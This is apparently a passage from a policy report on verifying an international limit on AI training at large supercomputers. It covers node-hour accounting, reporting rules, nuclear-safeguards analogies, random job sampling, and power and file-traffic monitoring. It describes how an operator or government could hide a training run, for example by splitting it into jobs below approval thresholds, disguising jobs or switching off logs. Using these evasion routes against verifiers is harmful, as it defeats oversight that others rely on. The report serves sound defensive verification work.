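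The team may be honest, since it would have used 100,000 node-hours if its code ran at 18% of peak, which is slow but believable. Baker and colleagues recognize that high efficiency estimates can leave honest operators unable to explain their own use. They suggest choosing a fraction of peak that operators can reach in practice and helping them reach it, possibly with compensation.

Node-hours are a poor measure of operations because the number of operations per hour varies so much. Baker and colleagues put the utilization of AI chips between below 1% and around 90% of peak, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the code. Utilization here means the fraction of a chip's peak speed, whereas a facility's utilization is the fraction of its nodes running jobs. On Frontier, that range is about 5.5×10¹⁶ to 5×10¹⁸ FLOP per node-hour. An award of one million node-hours could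 therefore involve less than 10²³ FLOP or almost 5×10²⁴ for the same charge.

The first approach is close to useless for ordinary simulations. If the verifier assumed that codes reach 65% of the 16-bit peak, the operations of a fluid-dynamics code that reached 2% would account for only about 3% of its node-hours. The other 97% would look like spare capacity, although the nodes were running the declared simulation the whole time. Estimating operations from power is also difficult, because the energy a chip needs for each operation changes with the number format, the amount of data it moves and the temperature.

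Matching physical patterns suits a science machine better because the verifier doesn't have to convert a simulation into an equivalent amount of AI training. The verifier could run the declared code on similar hardware, record its power use over time, and compare that with the production job's. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its expected pattern, and use the hours saved for something else.

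## Following a project from award to published result

A balanced account shows which projects used the hours, but not what each project did with them. Allocation programs collect some evidence of what was done, because teams have to report their progress and usually want to publish. A verifier can compare the reports and papers with the proposal and the job records. The comparison needs only documents, so it could begin early in an agreement. Its main weakness is that the reports link few node-hours to particular results.

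### What a team owes after its award

ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* sets the due dates for reports from INCITE and ALCC projects at Argonne. At Oak Ridge, principal investigators sign OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) before the facility opens any accounts for the project. They promise to keep all work within the approved scope, report any change of scope and supply copies of publications. Oak Ridge asks for notice of changes so that it can reconsider export controls, but the notices would also help a verifier.

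| Award | Reports during the project | Report at the end |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE 2026, at Argonne | April 1, July 1, October 1 | February 1, 2027 for the year, or March 15 for the whole project |
| ALCC 2025–26, at Argonne | October 1, January 1, April 1 | August 15, 2026 |
| Discretionary, at Argonne | None | None |
| Discretionary, at Oak Ridge | On request | Closeout report |
| EuroHPC Regular Access | Progress report, for continuations | Within three months |

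The gap in the table is at Argonne, where ALCF does not require project reports from discretionary awards. On Aurora, those awards may total many times the tolerance.

In Europe, *EuroHPC Access*, from the Slovenian center that hosts the Joint Undertaking's HPC Vega machine, describes the progress report as a document teams submit when applying to continue a project. A team that wants only one year of access may therefore report nothing until its computing is over. National programs set their own schedules. LRZ's *Reporting obligations on SuperMUC-NG* requires projects on the German machine to submit a status report every 12 months and a final report within three months of the project's end. GRNET's *Progress Reports* gives production projects on Greece's ARIS system two months to report and preparatory projects one month.

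Argonne also emails every INCITE and ALCC project a weekly status report on its award. These emails probably include the hours used. If so, a principal investigator at a foreign university receives about fifty dated statements a year that the operator can't retract. If the operator later changed the project's total, anyone who had kept the emails could use them to show the discrepancy.

### What the forms ask about hours and work

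On Argonne's year-end form, the ALCF *End of Year Summary*, the team can comment on how it used its allocation, for example on quiet periods while it developed code or busy periods during a large set of runs. The team then copies in the milestones from its proposal and gives the status of each.

The list of papers is the most useful part of the form for a verifier, because the team must include a sentence on how each paper relates to the project. One of the form's examples, from an older machine called Theta, describes a paper as the product of a month-long campaign on 2,000 nodes, or about 1.4 million node-hours. A verifier can therefore use a single sentence to account for a very large number of hours. But the other example only gives an award as the source of the data, so a verifier can't use it to account for any particular number of hours.

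Oak Ridge's forms are weaker on this point. OLCF's quarterly form for discretionary projects covers milestones, publications, software releases and codes, but has no question about hours used. In its *Industry Project Closeout Report (Non Proprietary)*, OLCF requests details of simulations, including the resources used, only "if possible". EuroHPC JU (2024) requires the final report for its AI and data-intensive call to include the results and "qualitative feedback" on the use of resources. The operators meter the hours themselves, so they have little reason to ask, but a verifier needs the team to connect those hours to the work.

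Both Oak Ridge forms do include a table in which the team marks the kinds of arithmetic its main codes perform, such as dense linear algebra, Monte Carlo methods or calculations on grids. Neural network training consists largely of dense linear algebra, but so does some legitimate physics, so a mark in that column is no cause for suspicion. If a team marked only grids, however, the verifier should expect its jobs to look like grid calculations. The table has no column for machine learning, and Oak Ridge should add one.

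INCITE collects much better information when a multiyear project applies for another year. INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires the percentage of node-hours used on each machine, the distribution of job sizes and the number of users. Applicants must also link the hours to particular results where possible. They report the code's speed as a percentage of peak, estimate how much computing goes to development and other nonproduction runs, and explain any change in objectives, methods or personnel. An updated milestone table lists the node-hours, software and status of each milestone.

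At renewal, experts judge whether the team did what it had planned, and INCITE can reduce or end the award. This review is the only time anyone compares what a team promised with how it used the machine. AuroraGPT had to pass such a review before its award almost quadrupled.

Renewals are due too early to cover the full year, though. The deadline for 2027 renewals was July 20, 2026, so applicants could report on little more than half of 2026 and had to forecast the rest. Projects in their final year don't file a renewal. The simplest improvement would be to require the renewal's usage section and milestone table from every project at the end of every year, including discretionary projects above 28,000 node-hours on Frontier. Teams that train models would also report the number of parameters, the training FLOP and the location of the weights.

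### Penalties for late reports

Argonne blocks new jobs from the principal investigator and users of a project whose quarterly report is more than 30 days late. After 90 days, it disables their accounts. Oak Ridge suspends a project's jobs when its report is one month late, and suspends its users' logins to every system at the facility after three months.

Programs enforce final reports by threatening a team's next award, because the team has already finished computing on the current one. If an ALCC team's final report is more than 15 days late, Argonne blocks any new ALCC project with the same principal investigator or co-investigators. EuroHPC may disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group, which gives junior members a reason to press their leader to submit the report.

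These penalties enforce only the filing of reports, not their accuracy. Argonne lifts its restrictions within three business days after the team submits the missing document, so a team could restore its access with a vague or false report. For false reports, Oak Ridge has to rely on its general rules, under which a user can lose their account and allocation and face legal action for misuse. Under an agreement, the verifier would need a separate rule that a project stays open until someone has compared its report with the job records.

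### A desk check for one project

That comparison can be done at a desk. Suppose a fluid-dynamics team wins 600,000 node-hours on Frontier. It plans ten runs, each taking 12 hours on 4,000 nodes, and sets aside the remaining time for testing and analysis. A year or two later, the file on this invented project looks like this:

| Document | What it shows | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ten production runs | 480,000 |
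| Proposal | Testing and analysis | 120,000 |
| Job records | Total charged | 590,000 |
| Final report | Seven runs finished | 336,000 |
| Papers and released data | Results of four of those runs | 192,000 |

The total charged is close to the award, so the node-hour account shows nothing unusual. But public results support only 192,000 of the 590,000 node-hours, about a third. For another 144,000, the verifier has the team's statement that it finished three more runs. If testing and analysis took the planned 120,000, the remaining 134,000 have no result or explanation. At 35% of peak, those node-hours could supply 2.6×10²³ FLOP of training, more than twice the draft agreement's limit for existing models.

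The verifier can also check whether the published runs should have cost as much as the team was charged. For a simulation that advances in time steps,

node-hours = nodes × seconds per step × number of steps ÷ 3,600

The proposal's scaling evidence gives the seconds per step, and the paper normally gives the number of steps or enough detail to work it out. If the code needs 1.5 seconds per step on 4,000 nodes and each published run has 28,800 steps, each run should take 48,000 node-hours, as planned. This estimate could be far too high if the team has since improved its code. At twice the speed, the seven finished runs would need only 168,000 node-hours, leaving another 168,000 free for something else. The verifier should therefore use the latest measured speed, which others could measure again if the code is released.

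For an AI project, the calculation starts with the model's active parameters and training tokens. The two Aurora language models that Vooturi and colleagues describe took about 3×10²² FLOP each. At 35% of peak performance, training both would take about 18,000 node-hours, less than 4% of a 500,000 node-hour award. A team with an award of that size would have to account for the rest with failed attempts, smaller experiments, evaluation or unpublished models.

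A mismatch worth pursuing would be any of these:

- More than 28,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 16,000 on Aurora, with no run, test or failure to explain them. An efficient team could break the 10²³ limit with that much.
- A main code that appears in neither the proposal nor a notice of changed scope.
- Many long jobs on a few dozen nodes, when the team had argued that it needed thousands of nodes at once.
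- Results that should have cost far less computing than the team used.
- A large project that has produced no paper, data, software or thesis several years after its award.

Honest projects will produce most of these at some point. In the invented example, three runs that crashed after about 11 hours each would explain the missing 134,000 node-hours. Argonne's year-end form mentions funding trouble and changes of scientific scope as reasons a project might depart from its plan. Teams also replace codes, lose staff, or find halfway through that a smaller simulation answers the question.

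The program may have changed the award too. According to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than 25% of its allocation by March 1, 2027 will lose half its unused balance. The team would probably have to drop some runs. The verifier should ask for the evidence an innocent cause would have left, such as error logs from a crash or the program's email about a reduction. Argonne also assigns a staff member to help each INCITE project throughout its award. That person should know why the plans changed, but works for the operator.

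Some of the evidence is deleted quickly. Oak Ridge deletes a project's remaining data 90 days after the project ends, and may delete files in its temporary work areas after 90 days without use. Teams with sensitive data must remove everything within 30 days of the project's end. On Vega, users have one month to copy their data elsewhere and then three more to send the final report, so the files may be gone before the verifier has a report to compare them with. An agreement should require operators to keep the data, or at least the logs and input files, until the desk check is complete.

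Even with good records, the desk check is too imprecise to clear a whole machine. If INCITE teams' reports accounted for 90% of the hours they used on Frontier in 2024, which would be impressive record-keeping by scientific standards, the unexplained 10% would be 4.1 million node-hours, or 15 times the tolerance. The check is better used to choose which projects to inspect.

### Papers as evidence

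A published paper is harder to fake than a progress report because specialists read it, try to build on it and sometimes find errors. The duty to publish varies. Oak Ridge's users promise their "best efforts" to publish in an open journal or conference proceedings. *EuroHPC*, the University of Stuttgart's guide for its researchers, describes publication as compulsory for Regular and Extreme Scale projects.

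The credit line in a paper should let a verifier trace the paper to an award. Oak Ridge's standard wording names only the facility and its government contract, which are the same for every project, so the verifier would have to match papers to projects by author and subject. EuroHPC's wording for its AI and data-intensive call includes the project number and each machine used, and Oak Ridge could easily do the same. Neither gives node-hours, and a project could use a paper that credits three machines to explain the same work three times, so the verifier should keep a list of the runs each paper has already been used to explain.

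Publication is slow compared with a training run. EuroHPC's AI and data-intensive projects that started in June 2024 could compute until June 2025 and had three months after that to submit a final report. The Joint Undertaking could publish the report from June 2026, two years after the start. Journal papers can take longer, because the team has to analyze its data and pass peer review. A prohibited model that took a week to train on LUMI would have been finished for years before the absence of a paper seemed unusual.

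How suspicious a missing paper is depends on how many honest projects publish nothing. Take two invented rates. If a fifth of honest projects had published nothing after three years, that would be about 15 of INCITE's 75 projects for 2026, and a missing paper would be very weak evidence of a problem. If the rate were one in fifty, the verifier would have only one or two projects to ask about. An inspectorate could estimate the real rate by taking old INCITE award lists and recording when each project's first credited paper appeared. A facility's annual paper count isn't enough, because a few productive teams can account for many of the papers. The inspectorate should calculate the rate separately for each field and for AI work, where a team may have commercial reasons to hold back a model.

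### Users who misused research computers

The best-known cases of misuse involve cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn digital money by running repetitive calculations. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation told Congress about a researcher who had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. He had used more than $150,000 worth of foundation-supported computing to earn between $8,000 and $10,000. The universities found that he had no authorization and reported that he may have tried to conceal the work, in one case by connecting through a site in Europe. The inspector general's summary gives little detail on what first alerted the universities.

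In February 2018 the Russian nuclear weapons center at Sarov confirmed that some of its employees had tried to use its computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the authorities arrested several engineers. According to Russian press reports, the center's security department apparently noticed when the men tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet, although the machine was supposed to stay offline. If the engineers had wanted to train a model on data already inside the building, they would not have needed the internet connection that exposed them.

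In May 2020, outside attackers used stolen login credentials to enter academic computing centers in several European countries, including the Edinburgh center that ran ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer. Operators found the break-ins, took machines offline and shared technical details with each other. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centers, linked one group of attacks to cryptocurrency mining. At one site, the attackers set their software to run only at night to avoid notice.

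In none of these accounts did a progress report or a missing paper lead to the discovery. Local staff or security teams detected the misuse, and they had the access to do it. At Oak Ridge, for example, users have no expectation of privacy, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility can monitor everything they do and pass what it learns to investigators without telling the users. In all three cases, though, the people misusing the machines were deceiving the operator, whose staff wanted to catch them. The cases are therefore poor evidence about a government-ordered training run, which the same staff might be instructed to help with.

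## Who could audit the records and what they would see

Outsiders have to examine the records, since a laboratory's staff might be under orders to help the state cheat. Several bodies already review these facilities, but they routinely look at performance, money and access rather than whether jobs matched their stated purpose. Nuclear inspections are a much closer model for a verifier, because inspectors check a state's own accounts of its nuclear material on the assumption that the state might be cheating.

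### Who reviews the facilities now

The Department of Energy reviews Oak Ridge and Argonne through yearly operational assessments. Each facility writes its own assessment in answer to the department's questions, and reviewers then read it. The 2024 assessments cover user support, operations, allocation, innovation, risk, safety, security and strategic results, with numerical targets for some of these. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility scored 4.4 out of 5 for user satisfaction, against a target of 3.5. Jobs that each used at least a fifth of Polaris accounted for 61.4% of INCITE's node-hours on that machine, against a target of 20%. The facility had received no recommendations from the previous year's review.

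These topics don't include whether a project ran what it had proposed. A violation could even help a center meet the job-size target, because an undeclared training run on 2,000 Frontier nodes would increase the share of time going to large jobs. The allocation chapter assesses fairness mainly between programs, by comparing their use with the intended 60/30/10 split. Argonne hired statisticians at Northern Illinois University to run its user survey, but it compiles its usage figures itself.

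Oak Ridge's own staff come closer to checking purpose. According to Abraham and colleagues, an export control officer reads the scope of work of every user project, including the discretionary ones that no outside panel sees. The facility supported 639 projects in 2024. The officer is looking for sensitive technology, but could easily ask about planned training FLOP too. Security staff have also developed a tool that spot-checks file systems for signs of intrusion and for unwanted data in AI data sets, and they plan to scan language models that users bring to the facility. If they also scanned models that users train there, they might find one that nobody had declared. But the operator runs both checks, so they're of little use if the operator is helping to cheat.

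The department also grades each laboratory as a whole. The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gives Argonne an A for the quality and productivity of its research and an A- for building and operating research facilities. These grades are too broad to show what any one project did.

The department's inspector general has stronger powers. The office audits spending, investigates fraud and waste, and evaluates the department's cybersecurity every year. It can demand records from the laboratories, so it could compare proposals with job records. Such offices do sometimes deal with misused computing time, as the National Science Foundation's inspector general did in the 2014 bitcoin case. But the president can remove an inspector general, and other governments would be unlikely to accept one's word on whether the United States was cheating.

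Representatives of the European Union and the participating states sit on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's governing board, which oversees the rules on access. The European Court of Auditors, the Union's external auditor, gives an opinion each year on whether the Joint Undertaking's accounts are reliable and its payments lawful. This audit would probably miss a diverted allocation, because researchers aren't charged for access and a team that used its hours for something else would leave no improper payment to find. The board is more promising, because the host country's neighbors have seats on it and could ask for more than the annual accounts.

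### How nuclear inspectors use a state's own accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The state must keep accounts of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency must make full use of those accounts and avoid duplicating them, but it must also take its own measurements.

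The accounts divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, the operator also measures what is actually there, which is called taking a physical inventory. The calculation for each area is

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + material received or produced − material shipped or lost − closing physical inventory

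Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. Its books show 90 kilograms, but the physical inventory finds 89.6, so 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate only to within half a kilogram, that difference may be only measurement error. The agency's conclusion for each area therefore gives the amount unaccounted for and its limits of accuracy.

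This is very similar to the balance of node-hours, and most of the other elements have a counterpart in computing:

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart at a supercomputer | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | Nodes, accelerators, network and power supply | Well |
| Material balance area | One machine, including its debugging and on-demand nodes | Well |
| Ledger of material | Job records, node states, and transfers between projects | Well, if nobody alters them |
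| Difference between what one site ships and another receives | Difference between the facility's account and a team's own record of its hours | Partly |
| Reports to the agency | Monthly accounts and job records | Well |
| Significant quantity | The tolerance | Well, but it changes with each machine |
| Material unaccounted for | The unexplained balance, with a margin of error | Well |
| Physical inventory | A count of nodes | Poorly |
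| Inspectors' own measurements | Power and network readings | Only while the job is running |

The agreement also allows the agency's governing board to act if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no diversion took place, even without proof that one did. An AI agreement could treat an unexplained balance above the tolerance the same way. The operator would then have to account for the missing hours, and the verifier wouldn't need to work out what had run in them.

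### Where the comparison fails

If inspectors doubt a nuclear plant's records, they can have the material measured again. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA commonly does this in response to some ambiguous findings, even though it is slow and costly. A verifier can't do the same with node-hours, because computation leaves no material to measure afterwards. Counting Frontier's nodes in December shows how much work the machine could have done in March, but not what it did. A prohibited training run leaves a model behind, but someone can copy the weights to a few drives and delete the original.

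The verifier therefore has to collect independent evidence while the machine is working. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure, with seals and surveillance as important complements. At a supercomputer, the verifier would have to rely much more on live measurements. The IAEA has experience with this kind of monitoring on a large scale. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals worldwide.

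With little effort, the operator could make later changes to the records detectable. Each night it could compute a cryptographic hash of the day's job records, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered an entry. The operator would send only the hash to the verifier and keep the records. Inspectors who came six months later could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the records since that night. This wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start, but the government would have to invent any false entries the same day.

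Auditors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. A state that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, which gives inspectors some time. A prohibited run could finish in little more than a day on Aurora, and the government would then have a working model. Monthly reports could deter such a run by making later discovery likely, but they couldn't stop it.

INFCIRC/153 is also a weak precedent for the countries that matter most here. The agency wrote it for states that had given up nuclear weapons, so the United States and China never had to accept it in full. Even the states it binds may withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that the treaty doesn't prohibit, such as submarine reactors. They must tell the agency how much material they withdraw, but they don't have to reveal anything classified about the activity. If an AI agreement copied that exemption, a government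 could exempt El Capitan or a similar machine from inspection by calling its work military.

Nuclear accounts, like allocation records, can't reveal undeclared facilities. After inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared program, the IAEA strengthened its system, and it now also aims to provide assurance that states have no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Four levels of access

How much an auditor could establish depends on what the operator lets them see. The levels build on each other:

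| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could establish | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries | Award lists, fact sheets, yearly assessments, papers | The projects and people exist, and the totals roughly balance | Few |
| Full proposals and ledgers | Run plans, codes, reviews, charges and transfers | The purpose is plausible and each project's hours add up | Unpublished ideas, company plans |
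| Job records | Project, user, nodes, start and end of every job | The jobs fit the run plan | Users' privacy, company schedules |
| Presence on site | Hardware, code, input files, sensors, staff | The records describe the real machine | Health data, export-controlled codes, security |

An auditor could have the first level of access today. That would be enough to catch an invented scientist or a badly wrong total, but it would leave gaps many times the tolerance. The second and third levels would allow a proper account, and they expose less than one might expect because job records contain no results or code. For ordinary open science, it seems reasonable to give the verifier all proposals, ledgers and job records routinely, and to use site visits to check samples and investigate discrepancies.

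Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious facility or activity more closely, and may eventually have people read the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its machines during the investigation. Each step takes more of the operator's time and exposes more confidential information, so an honest facility has a good reason to keep its records in order.

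### Unpublished ideas and company secrets

Scientists may worry that a full proposal would give away the ideas for their next paper. That risk already exists, because INCITE's reviewers include specialists in the same field. An inspectorate could reduce it by applying INCITE's conflict-of-interest rules to its own staff and by reading proposals at the facility without taking copies. INFCIRC/153 allows a similar arrangement for especially sensitive design information, which inspectors examine on the state's premises and can return to later. It also limits the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needs.

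Companies would risk more by sharing job records. A competitor could learn from a series of records when Type One Energy was running its largest simulations, though a job record wouldn't reveal the design of the company's fusion plant. On Lux, where AMD will do its own development work, the timing of jobs might hint at when a product is due. The operator could replace project and user names with codes and keep the key on site. Inspectors would see every job's size and timing but would learn the names only for the jobs they chose to examine. This would also protect users' privacy. Oak Ridge could reliably match a code to a person, because a notary or an approved official verifies each user's identity before the facility activates the login token.

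A stricter remedy is an automated compliance test that returns only "yes" or "no", as Baker and colleagues suggest. At a supercomputer, a program that both sides had examined could read the full job records and report whether the unexplained balance was below the tolerance. Even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm, so a company could reasonably insist on a yes-or-no answer. But inspectors would learn very little from a "no", and would then have to ask for the details the company wanted to protect.

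It also matters whom the inspectors tell. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, apart from limited reporting to its own board. The draft from Scher and colleagues would instead have its technical body share information about declared training runs with the United States and China so that each could verify them independently. Both governments might therefore get details of a model that a European company trained on LUMI. The nuclear rule is better for the company, but two rivals who don't trust the inspectorate will want to see the evidence themselves. A possible compromise is to share the balances routinely and the project details only in a dispute.

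### Health data and export-controlled codes

Oak Ridge sorts its projects by sensitivity, and auditors could use the same categories. The first is open research with no proprietary or sensitive data. The second covers proprietary work, sensitive subjects and moderately controlled technology. The third adds health records, other personal data and technology under the American arms-export rules. Auditors could read everything in the first category and negotiate access to the others.

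For the veterans' health project, a description of the data and a token count might not be enough, because the draft agreement requires the team to submit the training data itself. The agreement does provide for supervised access, logs of who looked at what, and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. But the technical body can refuse to approve the run if its staff don't get enough access. The hospital system would then have to show foreign inspectors some of its records or give up training the model.

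Keeping the data for a later check also risks a leak. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods, encryption, and letting the data's owner keep it until a verifier asks for it. The last option works less well for the veterans' records, because a department of the government under suspicion owns them. An independent hospital would be a better custodian.

Export controls are a harder legal problem. Scher and colleagues point out that American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export that requires a license. If a team's training code were export-controlled, the laboratory might break the law by showing it to the Chinese inspector whose approval the draft requires. Congress would have to create an exception, or the laboratory would have to move such projects to a machine under different inspection rules. Choosing an inspector from an allied country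 would make the license easier to get but would do little to reassure China.

A government that wanted to hide a run would have a reason to put it in the most restricted category. The verifier should therefore add up the hours of all projects it can't examine and treat them as unexplained until some other method accounts for them. If those hours came to only 3% of Frontier's yearly capacity, they would still be almost nine times the tolerance.

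### Security of the machine and sensitive sites

Site visits worry operators because an inspector could steal data or plant a device. The facility can supervise visits and ban outside electronics, but then the verifier has to trust the facility's own instruments. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's approach, in which inspectors install measuring devices and read the logs on site while the owner watches. The owner can also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing but take measurements. INFCIRC/153 lets a state object to a particular inspector, in which case the agency proposes another. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency refers the matter to its board.

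The draft agreement lets verification vary between clusters, so a sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. One reason Scher and colleagues give for this variation is that a former AI training center needs closer watching than most other clusters. They also expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to resist inspection of computers that may have nothing to do with AI, so less intrusive verification could make the agreement easier to sign. They acknowledge that countries might see unequal treatment as unfair, which could weaken the agreement.

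This flexibility would help least at the supercomputers with the weakest records. Frontier could accept frequent visits with little harm because it has outside reviewers, foreign users and mostly open projects. A weapons laboratory's machine may have none of these, and its operator would also admit the fewest inspectors. If the operator wants to keep inspectors out, it should have to accept more sensors, because the verifier would have almost no other evidence.

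## Testing whether jobs were what the records say

A job record doesn't show what the nodes computed, so a job filed under a turbulence project could be a training run. Investigating every job would take far too long, but a verifier with access to the records can test a random sample large enough to very likely include a hidden run of a given size.

### How many jobs to test

The sample should give every node-hour, rather than every job, the same chance of selection. An easy way is to pick a node and a minute at random and test the job that the records show on that node at that time. A job that held 2,000 nodes for six hours is then 12,000 times as likely to be picked as a job that held one node for one hour.

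Suppose a prohibited run takes 520,000 node-hours on Frontier, split into about 85 jobs that each use 512 nodes for 12 hours. If the machine ran 200,000 jobs that year (an invented figure), 475 random draws in which every job was equally likely to be picked would have an 18% chance of including at least one of the 85. Weighting the draws by node-hours would raise the chance to 95%.

The calculation needs two quantities. Let *f* be the share of node-hours that belong to misdeclared jobs, and *p* the probability that the test catches such a job when it comes up. One draw then finds a violation with probability *fp*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *fp*)ⁿ. So

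chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *fp*)ⁿ

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.3% of Frontier's year at 35% of peak. With a perfect test, 47 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 0.63% and require about 475 draws for the same chance, or about 950 if the test catches only half of the misdeclared jobs drawn.

| Machine | Hidden run, and fraction of peak it reaches | Share of the year's node-hours | Draws with a perfect test | Draws if the test catches half |
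|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% | 6.3% | 47 | 94 |
| Frontier | 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% | 0.63% | 475 | 950 |
| Frontier | 10²⁴ FLOP at 65% | 0.34% | 880 | 1,760 |
| Frontier | 10²³ FLOP at 65% | 0.034% | 8,800 | 17,600 |
| LUMI | 10²⁴ FLOP at 65% | 1.1% | 280 | 560 |
| Aurora | 10²⁴ FLOP at 65% | 0.17% | 1,740 | 3,480 |

(The shares assume that jobs fill the whole year. Idle time would raise them slightly and reduce the draws.)

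The number of draws needed depends only on the share misreported, not on the number of records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses the same formula for records of a data center's network traffic, where 3,200 draws give a 96% chance of finding misreporting of 0.1%. A given training run is a smaller share of a faster machine's year, so Aurora needs about six times as many draws as LUMI to find the same run.

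If inspecting a job takes half a day, which is a guess, one person could check 475 draws in about a year. That seems affordable for a machine as expensive as Frontier. Checking the 8,800 draws needed for the 10²³ limit on existing models would take one person about twenty years, so for that limit the verifier would have to rely mainly on automatic checks of every job.

The verifier should draw jobs only after the operator has committed to the records, for example by sending the nightly hash. Otherwise the operator would know which records to prepare. But it can't wait until the end of the year, because Oak Ridge may delete temporary files after 90 days. Drawing about nine jobs a week would satisfy both conditions.

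Raw job records also need cleaning before a verifier samples from them. *Evaluating Malleable Job Scheduling in HPC Clusters using Real-World Workloads* (2026) uses records from three retired machines, including Cori at the Berkeley center. In the raw data, jobs appeared to occupy more than 4,000 nodes at once on a part of Cori that had only 2,388. The excess came from jobs that shared nodes and from entries split by day. A verifier who sampled from such records would give the shared-node jobs too much weight.

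### False alarms and jobs from the same project

Even a good test will flag some honest jobs. Suppose it catches 90% of misdeclared jobs and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. If someone had hidden a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Frontier at 35% of peak, 475 draws would produce about three correct alarms and 14 false ones. There would still be about 14 alarms if nothing were hidden, so an alarm is only a reason to look more closely. The closer look will also miss some violations. If it too catches 90%, the combined *p* is 0.81 and the verifier needs about 590 draws.

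False alarms tend to come in groups. If the test misclassifies a climate code as training, it will flag nearly every job that runs the code. The 14 alarms might come from two or three projects, and a conversation with each team could settle all of them.

A better reason to examine a project's hours together is that the project could split one large training run into jobs that each need no approval. In the example above, each 12-hour job on 512 nodes would perform about 1.2×10²² FLOP, but a job half as long would stay below the draft agreement's threshold for inspectors' approval. An inspector who saw only one of the shorter jobs would see no violation. To detect the violation, the inspector would have to add up the jobs and check whether each one started from the model that the previous one saved. So whenever the verifier draws a training job, it should pull the records of the whole project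 and of any other project that continued the same model.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that the test's successes and failures are independent. A test that misses one disguised job will probably miss the next job with the same disguise. Suppose *p* is 0.5 because the test always detects half of all disguises and never detects the rest. Then no number of draws can raise the chance of discovery above 50%, and the 950 draws in the table would give a lower chance than the table states. To do better, the verifier would need a different kind of evidence.

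Sampling takes far fewer draws once a desk check has raised doubts about one project. If 520,000 hidden node-hours were inside an award of 2 million, they would make up 26% of the project's time, and ten draws from its jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden job.

### Program logs and file traffic

For a sampled job, the verifier should start with evidence that reveals little sensitive information and takes little effort to collect. Some centers log which program each job started and which software libraries it loaded. XALT is a widely used tool for this. An inspector can compare the log with the list of codes in the project's milestone table. If a job from a fluid-dynamics project loaded PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, the inspector would ask why.

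Projects will often have an innocent reason to load a training library. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes scientific campaigns that increasingly mix data preparation, training, inference (running a trained model) and simulation on the same facility. The MIT alloy group, for example, would have good reason to load such a library. Finding training software is more significant when the project declared that it would train nothing. A search that finds none is only weak evidence that no training took place, because anyone can rename a program.

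File traffic is harder to explain away. Darshan, a tool developed at Argonne, summarizes what a job reads and writes. A run that trains a language model usually keeps reading new text until the run ends, while many simulations read little after they start. Both also save their state in files called checkpoints, and the size of these files can rule out larger models. For example, a job that never wrote more than 10 gigabytes can't have saved a 16-bit model with more than about 5 billion parameters.

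Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic into and out of the whole facility. Devices on the cables would hash the data, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. The proposal is aimed at companies that serve language models, and it would detect a model being taken out of the facility, not its training. At a science center, it would also have to detect a model of less than a terabyte among the transfers of projects that move hundreds of terabytes.

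Centers collect logs like these to help users and diagnose faults, so what they keep will vary. The logging software also runs on the operator's machine, so an operator who was helping to cheat could switch it off for certain jobs, but would have to explain the gap.

### What power can and can't show

Facilities already measure a great deal about their nodes. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) combines 79 days of sensor data from a 118-node university cluster with the records of 13,266 jobs to detect faults. A verifier could use the same kind of data, preferably from its own meters, to test whether jobs were what the records say.

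Power readings are best at showing whether a node was working at all. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 at 63 to 96 watts with no work running. The same team's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) gives a figure of about 370 watts for an A100 during training. That difference is large enough to test the 11.2 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024 that were either idle or unexplained. If the records show a randomly selected node as free, its power reading should be at the idle level.

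Power is a much worse measure of how much computing a busy chip did. In the A100 experiments, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by nearly 2 with the values being multiplied. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect energy meter could fail to rule out, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format. If the verifier knows only the energy, the declared work and its number format, the upper limit is 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. That is a worst case, but the team also built runs that used as much energy as correctly declared ones but included hidden work of up to 41% on the same scale.

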